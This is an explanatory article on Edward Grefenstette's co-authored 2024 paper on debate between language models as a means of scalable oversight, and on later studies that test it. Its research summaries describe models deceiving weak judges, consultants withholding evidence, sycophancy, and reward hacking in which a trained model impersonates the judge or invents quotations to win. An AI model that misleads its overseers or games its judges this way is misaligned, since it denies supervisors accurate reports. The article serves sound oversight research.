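# Edward Grefenstette and debate between persuasive language models as a means of oversight

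## Who is Edward Grefenstette, and what problem does the debate paper address?

Edward Grefenstette is a computer scientist who works on machine learning and language. He is Director of Research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research unit, and an honorary professor at University College London (UCL). He is also one of ten authors of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), a paper on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In it, Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a procedure called debate, in which two large language models (LLMs) argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do tries to pick the right one. An LLM is a neural network trained on text to predict and produce language. Human judges who read the debates reached 88% accuracy, against 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible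 answers.

Akbir Khan of UCL led the work on the debate paper, John Hughes ran the experiments with LLM judges, and Dan Valentine ran those with human judges. Laura Ruis led the writing. The contributions statement lists Grefenstette as one of six people who "advised on research" and one of four who edited the paper. He signed it with his UCL affiliation, although he was already recruiting for Google DeepMind by September 2023.

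Grefenstette and his nine co-authors jointly conclude that debate is a promising way to supervise stronger models. He is not known to have proposed debate as a safety plan on his own.

### Career and current post

Grefenstette studied physics and philosophy as an undergraduate at Sheffield, then logic and the philosophy of language at St Andrews, and moved to Oxford's computer science department in 2008. His doctoral research there was on mathematical models of how word meanings combine into sentence meanings. He co-founded a start-up, Dark Blue Labs, and was briefly its chief technology officer before joining DeepMind as a research scientist. He later led work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) at Facebook AI Research in London, then became head of machine learning at Cohere, a company that builds language models. After Cohere he went to Google DeepMind, where he has led the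 Autonomous Assistants team.

The dated evidence for Grefenstette's current job is a little old. His Bluesky profile lists positions at Google DeepMind and UCL, but its latest entry is a job advertisement from 21 July 2025. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit as a senior vice president, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). No change to Grefenstette's job is known.

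He holds his honorary professorship at UCL DARK, the research group that published the code for the debate paper. Tim Rocktäschel, a UCL professor and co-author of the debate paper, is now one of the five leaders of BOLD, a publicly funded AI lab shared by Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. Grefenstette is not among the five people named in ELLIS's recruitment notice for the lab, *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026).

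### Why human labels run out

Developers commonly turn a raw language model into a usable assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score or rank the model's outputs. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly.

RLHF works only as well as its raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who has not read a novel can check whether a summary of it is fluent and plausible, but not whether it is accurate. If that person rates the summaries, a false one that reads well earns the same reward as a true one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, argue that under these conditions RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. They point to sycophancy, the tendency of models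 to agree with opinions a user seems to hold, as an early example.

Hiring better-qualified raters helps for a while, but Khan and colleagues expect it to stop helping once models surpass the experts too, because nobody can then supply the correct labels that most training methods depend on. Scalable oversight means supervision that still works when AI systems know or can do more than their supervisors.

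### The 2018 proposal

Debate entered this field through Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, written when all three worked at OpenAI. They began from a ladder of difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block, and a machine can learn by imitation. Other tasks are beyond the person, who can still recognise success: few people could steer an unfamiliar robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed. Further up, the person cannot judge the result unaided, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point the flaw out. But the alleged flaw might itself be bogus, in which case someone has to point that out as well, and so on. Irving and colleagues proposed to let the exchange run as a game:

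1. Two AI agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them to win as often as possible.

The game is a training method. Once training is over the agent can simply give its answer, and nobody has to hold the debate.

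Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, an agent that lies against a capable opponent will usually lose, and training will favour honest answers. Otherwise, training will favour whichever agent is better at misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

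Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge had stopped after any of these statements, the decision might have been wrong, so the exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The agents follow one line of argument to its end instead of listing every consideration, and if both agents are strong, the outcome is evidence about all the lines they did not follow.

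"AI safety via debate" supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The analogy replaces the human with a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. If H answers directly, it can settle the problems in the class P. If an agent may offer a supporting statement x for H to check, H can settle the problems in NP, where the answer is yes when some x exists for which H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent may then reply with y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts", which covers still more problems. If the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

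Counting primes shows how debate can help a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose Alice says that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when the true number is 78,498. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 80,000, so at least one of them is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty splits, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Alice could have avoided losing only by giving the right total at the start.

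Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, and it assumes a judge that never errs and agents that play perfectly. Even under those assumptions, the honest side might need an exponential number of steps to make its case, and the AI system had to be deterministic. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols that address both limits. The honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many, and the AI system can behave randomly.

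The 2018 paper contained one small experiment. Two agents looked at an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The experiment involved no language and no people, and its evidence could not be false, since every revealed pixel was part of the image. The paper treated that last feature as a requirement, because two agents cannot usefully argue over whether a coin came up heads if neither can show the coin.

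Seven years later, the central claim was still an assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate will not sabotage research inside an AI company. The argument depends on four claims, one of which is that a system that does well at debate is mostly honest. The sketch also lists research problems still to be solved.

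### A debate over a story

In the experiments with text, the judge's ignorance is artificial. The debaters can read a story that the judge cannot, a set-up known as information asymmetry, and short quotations take the place of the pixels. In an invented example, the question is why Captain Orr turns his ship back before it reaches port. One debater must argue that the fuel had run low, and the other that Orr wanted to escape an inspection.

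The first debater quotes Orr telling his crew, "There isn't enough left to get us there." On that evidence, the judge would choose the fuel. The second debater then quotes an earlier line, "Orr opened the valve and watched the reserve drain away." Software has matched both quotations against the story, so the first debater cannot deny that either line is there. It can say that Orr drained the tank by accident, but then it needs a line that supports this, and if the story has none, the judge will probably notice. The judge reaches the right answer without reading the story because only one of the two accounts fits both lines.

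The judge would have seen only the first quotation if the first debater had argued unopposed. And if the quotations had not been checked, that debater could have made up a line about a leaking tank.

### What earlier experiments had found

The first tests on questions of this kind were discouraging. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies in which human debaters wrote the arguments, first in single-turn debates and then in two-turn debates. Neither format helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions.

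Michael and colleagues got a better result the following year with longer debates. They used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of long texts. They kept only hard questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone with unlimited time got right. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story.

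The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and chose when to stop. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who ended on 90% for the correct answer scored about −0.15, one who stayed at 50% scored −1, and one who ended on 10% scored about −3.3. This scoring rewarded judges for reporting honest probabilities and for continuing only while another round seemed likely to be informative.

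For comparison, the researchers devised consultancy, in which the judge questions one expert who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also has only one source, which may be unreliable. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. In consultancy, 52% of the errors arose because the consultant kept the relevant evidence obscure, which a more skilled consultant would do more often.

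The comparison was imperfectly controlled because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June. By then the judges had months of practice and had seen the correct answer after every session, so the order probably favoured consultancy, if it favoured either.

When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters, Michael and colleagues no longer found any difference between debate and consultancy. They suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive as well as people, or that they had not worked hard enough on its instructions. Under either explanation, better AI debaters should restore debate's advantage, but an experiment with one model and one set of instructions could not test this. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan, later a co-author of the debate paper, reported work at Anthropic that trained LLM debaters by reinforcement learning,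 though with single-turn debates and no human judges.

Khan and colleagues reused the stories and the consultancy baseline from Michael and colleagues but replaced the human debaters with LLMs. They also built debaters of many strengths to measure whether judges become more or less accurate as debaters become more persuasive.

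## How did the experiment work, and what did it find?

Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024. Their debaters were five models that are now several generations old: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral. GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest, and the main results use it as the debater.

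### Questions, debaters and judges

The science-fiction stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and their median length is about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Khan and colleagues picked out hard questions much as Michael and colleagues had. QuALITY offers four answers to each question. The researchers kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had marked as most tempting, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

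Two copies of the same model debate for three rounds. Both write at the same time, so neither sees the other's argument until the next round. They are instructed to present an opening case, then attack the opponent's case, then give a defence. Each argument is limited to 150 words, so the transcript has at most 900.

Software checks each quotation, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labels it verified or unverified. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations, but a debater can still use real lines misleadingly. In one debate, the correct answer was that a girl called Teena goes with her neighbour Eddie to look for uranium and has lunch with him. The wrong answer was that he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The debater for the wrong answer quoted real lines in which Eddie explains nuclear reactions. Its opponent pointed out that he does so later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's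 mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The human judge gave the correct answer a probability of 85%.

Khan and colleagues compared this procedure with four others:

- **Interactive debate:** the judge can put questions to the debaters after each round.
- **Consultancy:** the baseline from Michael and colleagues, with an LLM as the consultant. It has 300 words per argument, so the transcript is as long as a debate. The accuracy figure gives equal weight to consultants with the right answer and consultants with the wrong one.
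- **Naive judge:** the judge sees only the question and the two answers.
- **Expert judge:** the judge reads the whole story.

The LLM judges favoured longer arguments, which is one reason for the word limits. They also favoured answers in certain positions, so the researchers had them judge every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time. With early versions of the instructions, the judge gave as much weight to quotations labelled unverified as to those labelled verified, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the labels affected its verdicts.

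### How accurate were the judges?

| What the judge had | LLM judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only (naive) | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story (expert) | 92.5% | 89%, from earlier research |

The naive LLM judge scored 48%, no better than a coin toss, which suggests that it had not memorised the stories in training. The expert judge scored 92.5%. Debate raised the score to 76%, closing about 63% of the gap between the naive and expert judges, while consultancy closed about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues reported that debate closed 60% of the gap. Stronger judge models gained more from debate than weaker ones.

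For the human study, the researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company and paid them $35 an hour. The recruits trained for a week on easier questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answers afterwards. In the second week, they answered hard questions without feedback. The researchers then kept 21 judges based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their written explanations. They did not select for accuracy, because nobody would have the correct answers in the situation they wanted to imitate. The final test used 47 questions and produced 953 judgements.

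Debate beat consultancy both when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two procedures were equally good, so the second result barely passes the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison is otherwise well controlled, since the same people judged the same 47 questions under both procedures and the assignment varied from judge to judge.

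The other two human figures are less comparable with the 88%. The naive 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so some of the 28-point gain could come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instead compares judges' answers with their beliefs before the debate. The 89% comes from the creators of QuALITY, who measured it on all the hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only the hard questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they treat 89% as a lower bound for people with the story. The 88% therefore does not show that reading a debate is as good as reading the story.

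Consultancy scores poorly because judges tend to believe the consultant. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming used the published code to repeat the experiment on a small scale, with 40 questions and GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge was right on 39 questions when the consultant defended the correct answer, but on only 13 when it defended the wrong one. The average is 65%, although Fleming's table gives 57.5%. With debate, the judge was right on 33 of the 40 questions.

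Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time is also a harsh test of consultancy. GPT-4-Turbo usually knows the answer once it has read the story, and a consultant free to choose would rarely defend the wrong one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that forcing consultants to argue for false answers can make consultancy artificially weak. This setup is a fair baseline for a model that may be trying to mislead, but it understates how well people would do with an honest one.

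Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask the debaters questions. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who had expected judges to steer the debaters towards whatever they were unsure of. When an LLM judge asked the questions, accuracy fell slightly. Elasky and colleagues found that questions had no significant effect in preliminary tests on other tasks.

Human judges rated their confidence in each verdict from 55% to 95%. Discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. This implies judges were right about 77% of the time on the discarded questions. A developer using debate to label data could therefore keep the confident verdicts and review the rest. Pooling several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. The human judges were, if anything, underconfident about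 debates, whereas the LLM judges were overconfident.

### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

A developer who already knew the right answers would not need debate. Khan and colleagues therefore wanted a measure of debating skill that uses only the judge's choices. They began with the win rate. If debater D₁ meets debater D₂ on N questions,

win rate of D₁ = (number of questions on which the judge picks D₁'s answer) / N

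Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters then swap sides on every question, and D₁'s two win rates are averaged. D₁ is the more persuasive debater if its average is above one half. This comparison doesn't require knowing which answer is correct.

The researchers converted these averages into Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players. If the two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of D₁ is

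1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Only the difference between two ratings matters, so they fixed plain Claude 2.1 at zero and chose the other ratings to reproduce the observed win rates as closely as possible.

To study truthfulness, they then returned to the answer key and gave each model two ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. Suppose a model rates 250 on the correct side and 50 on the wrong side. When it debates a copy of itself, the copy defending the correct answer has a 200-point advantage, so its expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 1 / 1.316, or about 76%. The judge is correct whenever that copy wins, so the judge's expected accuracy is also 76%. It would be 50% with no gap between the ratings and about 91% with a gap of 400 points.

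Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive in two ways. The more effective was best-of-N sampling:

1. The debater writes N versions of its next argument.
2. A preference model, which has not read the story, sees each version next to a stock reply from the opponent.
3. It gives the probability that the debater's answer is correct.
4. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate.

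In one example, two drafts argued that a narrator does not regard another character as a hero. They received probabilities of about 99.98% and 95.4%, so the first was selected. The main results use N = 16.

The other method was critique and refinement. A critic model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft to address it. This improved on a plain model, but less than best-of-N did. Neither method changes the underlying model, so Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* is wrong to say that the debaters had been trained to be persuasive. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later did train debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

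The researchers optimized their debaters for win rate rather than judge accuracy, because optimizing for accuracy would have rewarded debaters for conceding when they had to defend a false answer. Models trained with human feedback often do this. Conceding in those cases raises the judge's accuracy, but it also loses debates, which lowers the debater's Elo rating.

Twenty debaters, built from four of the models with different amounts of optimisation, then met in a tournament. Each played four opponents of similar standing, on 291 questions and from both sides. GPT-4-Turbo judged. Some of the results give a sense of the range:

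| Debater | Opponent | Debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, single draft | 77.4% |
| Claude 2.1, best of 4 | Claude 2.1, single draft | 59.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Claude 2.1, best of 16 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best of 8 | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 32 | 18.1% |

Extra drafts helped a great deal at first, but going from 16 to 32 brought GPT-4-Turbo no further gain.

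GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge in this tournament, so the debaters' arguments were selected to suit their judge. Part of the resulting gain was specific to that judge. The 77.4% in the first row fell to 72.8% when Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts, and to 64.3% when GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The rest of the gain carried over to these other judges, which had played no part in choosing the arguments.

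### More persuasive debaters, more persuasive consultants

Models were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. This advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, so optimising for persuasion helped the correct side more than the wrong one.

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 questions and measured how often the judge was right. The judge's accuracy correlated strongly with the debater's tournament rating. The correlation also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, though these judges were less accurate. Khan and colleagues describe this result, which gives the paper its title, as "weak evidence" for the 2018 proposal's claim that well-played debate brings out the truth.

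The tournament ratings mix persuasiveness with understanding of the story, because a stronger model is better at both, and the choice of model affected persuasiveness more than anything else. Accuracy also rose in the best-of-N results, which separate persuasiveness from understanding to some extent because the model stays the same and only the selection of arguments changes.

The evidence from human judges is more limited. In a separate test with 519 judgements, they did worse with two less persuasive debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60), than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. They did about equally well with these two, even though the gap between their ratings is larger than the gap between Claude 2.1 and the GPT-4-Turbo debater (rated 141). The ratings come from LLM judges, and people seem to find different things persuasive. The human results therefore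 compare strong debaters with weak ones, but don't show how judges' performance changes as persuasiveness gradually increases.

By contrast, the judge became less accurate as best-of-N made consultants more persuasive, because consultants arguing for the wrong answer improved more than those arguing for the right one.

Some of this contrast follows from the definitions. Let a be the share of questions on which the judge believes a consultant who has the correct answer, and b the share on which the judge believes one who has the wrong answer. The consultant's win rate is (a + b)/2, while the judge's accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2. If the consultant always convinces the judge, a = b = 1 and the judge's accuracy is 50%. In Fleming's replication, a was 97.5% and b was 67.5%. Raising a to its maximum would increase accuracy by just over one percentage point, but raising b to its maximum would lower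 it by about 16. In a debate between two copies of a model, general persuasiveness cancels out because one copy's win is the other's loss, so accuracy depends only on how much better the model argues for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

Khan and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback also contributes to the decline in consultancy, because it has already made models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Optimisation would then have more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, and might find deceptive strategies the model would not otherwise use. They measured the larger gain for wrong answers, but the rest is conjecture, because they did not compare models with and without such training or check whether the selected arguments were more deceptive.

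The researchers measured the correct side's growing advantage in debate but did not directly test what caused it. Their best clue comes from a test that removed parts of the debate. Without quotations, judges were less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When judges saw only the quotations, without the arguments, they were much more accurate than in the normal debate. The debaters' own prose therefore helped the wrong side, and the correct side's advantage came largely from the verified quotations. More persuasive debaters also used more of these quotations.

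Rebuttal may matter less than one would expect from the debate format. LLM judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. Arnesen and colleagues found that most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge saw two consultants' cases side by side, with neither consultant answering the other.

### Where the judges went wrong

The human judges gave 161 wrong verdicts in the final test. They were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues read all of these cases and labelled the causes, often more than one per case.

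In 67% of the errors in debates, the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations badly, which was the most common cause. In 26%, that debater failed to respond properly to its opponent, and in 26% the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Judges misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%.

One failed debate was about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. Paul and the narrator, both aliens, meet there. Paul says he is researching meat supplies, and the narrator then says he is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater quoted one of these statements and attributed it to Paul. In the story's next line, Paul frowns and objects that such tourism could spoil good meat, which makes clear that he is the one researching meat. The debater with the correct answer never quoted that line and repeated its first quotation in all three rounds. The judge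 chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. Julian Michael, whose own GPT-4 debaters had brought no benefit the year before, made a similar point to Quanta Magazine. He credited the team with getting models to debate well enough to produce results.

In consultancy, 74% of errors arose because the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. One such consultant claimed that a stranger called Haron Gorka was unknown in town because he was using a false name. The judge asked whether Gorka might be a visitor from another planet. The story has a line about his travels from a home near the star Canopus, but the consultant did not quote it and kept citing townspeople who had never heard of him. An honest consultant would also have had nothing to quote if the story had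 no such line, so the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding evidence or had none.

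## How far does the result carry?

Khan and colleagues tested debate under favourable conditions. The judge lacked access to a text, not skill, software checked the quotations, and the debaters leaned towards honesty and had not been trained to win. Other researchers have since removed these conditions, usually one or two at a time. By late 2026, debate had helped people and some AI judges even when nothing was hidden from them, but other AI judges gained nothing or became less accurate. Debate had also made a model in training less likely to exploit its judge's mistakes.

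### Judges who lack skill rather than information

A supervisor may have all the relevant material and still be unable to follow it. Khan and colleagues tried debate under these conditions before they turned to stories hidden from the judge, and it failed. When GPT-4 played every role in debates on ten standard benchmarks, the judge did worse than GPT-4 answering alone on all but TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. GPT-4 was already right on more than 70% of these questions, so the team moved to GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which it scored below 40%. But the debaters knew too little about these questions to build a persuasive case. The researchers also had GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, which did no better than it had without help.

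Khan and colleagues suggest that a judge who can read the story may ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, whereas a judge without the story has to use the debate. They blamed the failure with Claude 2 on the judge's poor reasoning and recommended trying again with newer models.

They reported these failures in an appendix. In the first version of the abstract, they wrote that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions, without naming the dataset. One reader objected online that this was too strong, since the result came from a single dataset and from debaters who knew more than the judges. The authors agreed that QuALITY was a narrow domain and promised to revise the abstract. The conference version limits the claim to "the QuALITY comprehension task". Another reader wanted "leads" in the title changed to "led", but the title did not change.

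Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind had weaker models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had little or no effect in that study when the judge could see all the material.

Newer models have done better on some of these tasks. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge a problem and a stronger model's solution, while a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In the three most capable pairings, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, and the judges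 improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong ones. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. For example, if the critic says a program fails on an empty list, the judge should work out what the program does with one. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The critic was also free to agree with the solution, so the experiment does not show what happens when one side has to defend a falsehood.

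People have also gained from debates in which nothing was hidden. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and divided them among five versions of the experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each person chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group that talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

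Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so 57.6% is a poor basis for labelling data. Pooling several people's answers, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could be chance with roughly 100 people in each group.

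The debates helped some AI judges and harmed others:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little need for a debate. Gemma, a much smaller model, had the most room to improve, but its score fell by 25 points.

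### Evidence that the judge can check

Without the quotation checker, a debater with the wrong answer could make up events in the story. In the debate about Teena and Eddie, it could invent a conversation on the hike in which Eddie explains isotopes. Its opponent would deny that this conversation takes place, but a dishonest opponent would also deny a real one. A judge who has never seen the story cannot tell which debater is lying, so the more convincing one would probably win.

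Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and expect useful forms of debate to rest on evidence that someone can verify, which might be experimental data in physics or the output of a simulator in mathematics. They leave open whether quotations would be enough if the evidence were a whole scientific literature instead of one short story. A strong model may also have learned things in training that it cannot trace to any source, and the judge would be unable to tell a true claim of this kind from an invented one.

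Debaters can still manipulate people when their evidence is accurate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had LLMs argue over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and forbade both sides to invent facts. They then rewrote one side's arguments to include a rhetorical device: an early piece of information that frames the case, extra length, professional jargon or a logical fallacy. Among 369 people, this shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the device, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

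The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the experiment used only four stories. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. If two copies of a model debate, both can use the same devices, so part of the effect should cancel out.

### Debaters trained towards honesty

All the debaters in the main experiment had gone through RLHF, which tends to make models more honest. This spoiled the debates on many other datasets. A debater defending a wrong answer to a mathematics question, for example, often conceded or pointed out the error in its own argument. Khan and colleagues could not prevent this by rewriting the instructions. They chose QuALITY partly because a long story contains enough suggestive quotations to support a wrong answer. Even on QuALITY, a small change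 in the consultant's instructions led to concessions on a further 3% of the questions.

Concessions make debate look better than it is, because a deceptive model would not concede. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. They tried a version of GPT-4 without RLHF as a debater, but it could barely follow the instructions.

Newer models need similar precautions. Carro and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to keep to its side's general position throughout, because two truthful debaters might otherwise say the same thing in different words.

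In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing dishonest debaters. They told a model to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, then trained it to convince a judge while a critic argued against it. The model learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, probably because that was an easier way to win. It also learned to ignore the instruction when trained without a critic, so the effect cannot be attributed to debate alone. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. They did not test a model that had learned deception in earlier training, which might be much harder to correct.

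### Training debaters to win

Best-of-16 sampling only chooses among arguments a model would have produced anyway, but training can lead to strategies the model would hardly ever have tried, including ways of fooling the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues, whose trained debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points, stayed close to the original experiment, with QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. They trained the debaters with a form of direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. They also trained the judge to give realistic probabilities. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, team member Julian Michael explained that they did this because the AI judge in the earlier work had accepted consultants' answers about 90% of the time. Consultancy's decline in that work may therefore be partly due to a judge that was too easily persuaded. With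 the new judge, debate was still the only procedure in which stronger models made the judge significantly more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues moved further from the original set-up. They used one model in two roles. As Alice, it solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution in at most 150 words. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. For comparison, they also trained Alice alone against the same judge.

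Without Bob, Alice learned to win approval by exploiting the judge's errors, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell.

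With Bob as critic, her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain matters less than accuracy staying near its peak afterwards, because a developer without an answer key could not see accuracy start to fall and would not know when to stop training.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every time. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution and easily swayed the judge. A quotation checker like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment would have caught the fake quotations. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

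Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to produce judge hacking unless the rules restrain the players. They point to a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the critic learned to sway the judge with spurious objections even as the solutions improved. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested whether their results extend to tasks without a clear right answer, where oversight is most needed.

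Researchers also disagree about whether the critic has to be trained. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment replaced training with best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute. For each problem, the group generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. It could then vary how strongly it selected for persuasive solutions, critiques or replies. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain.

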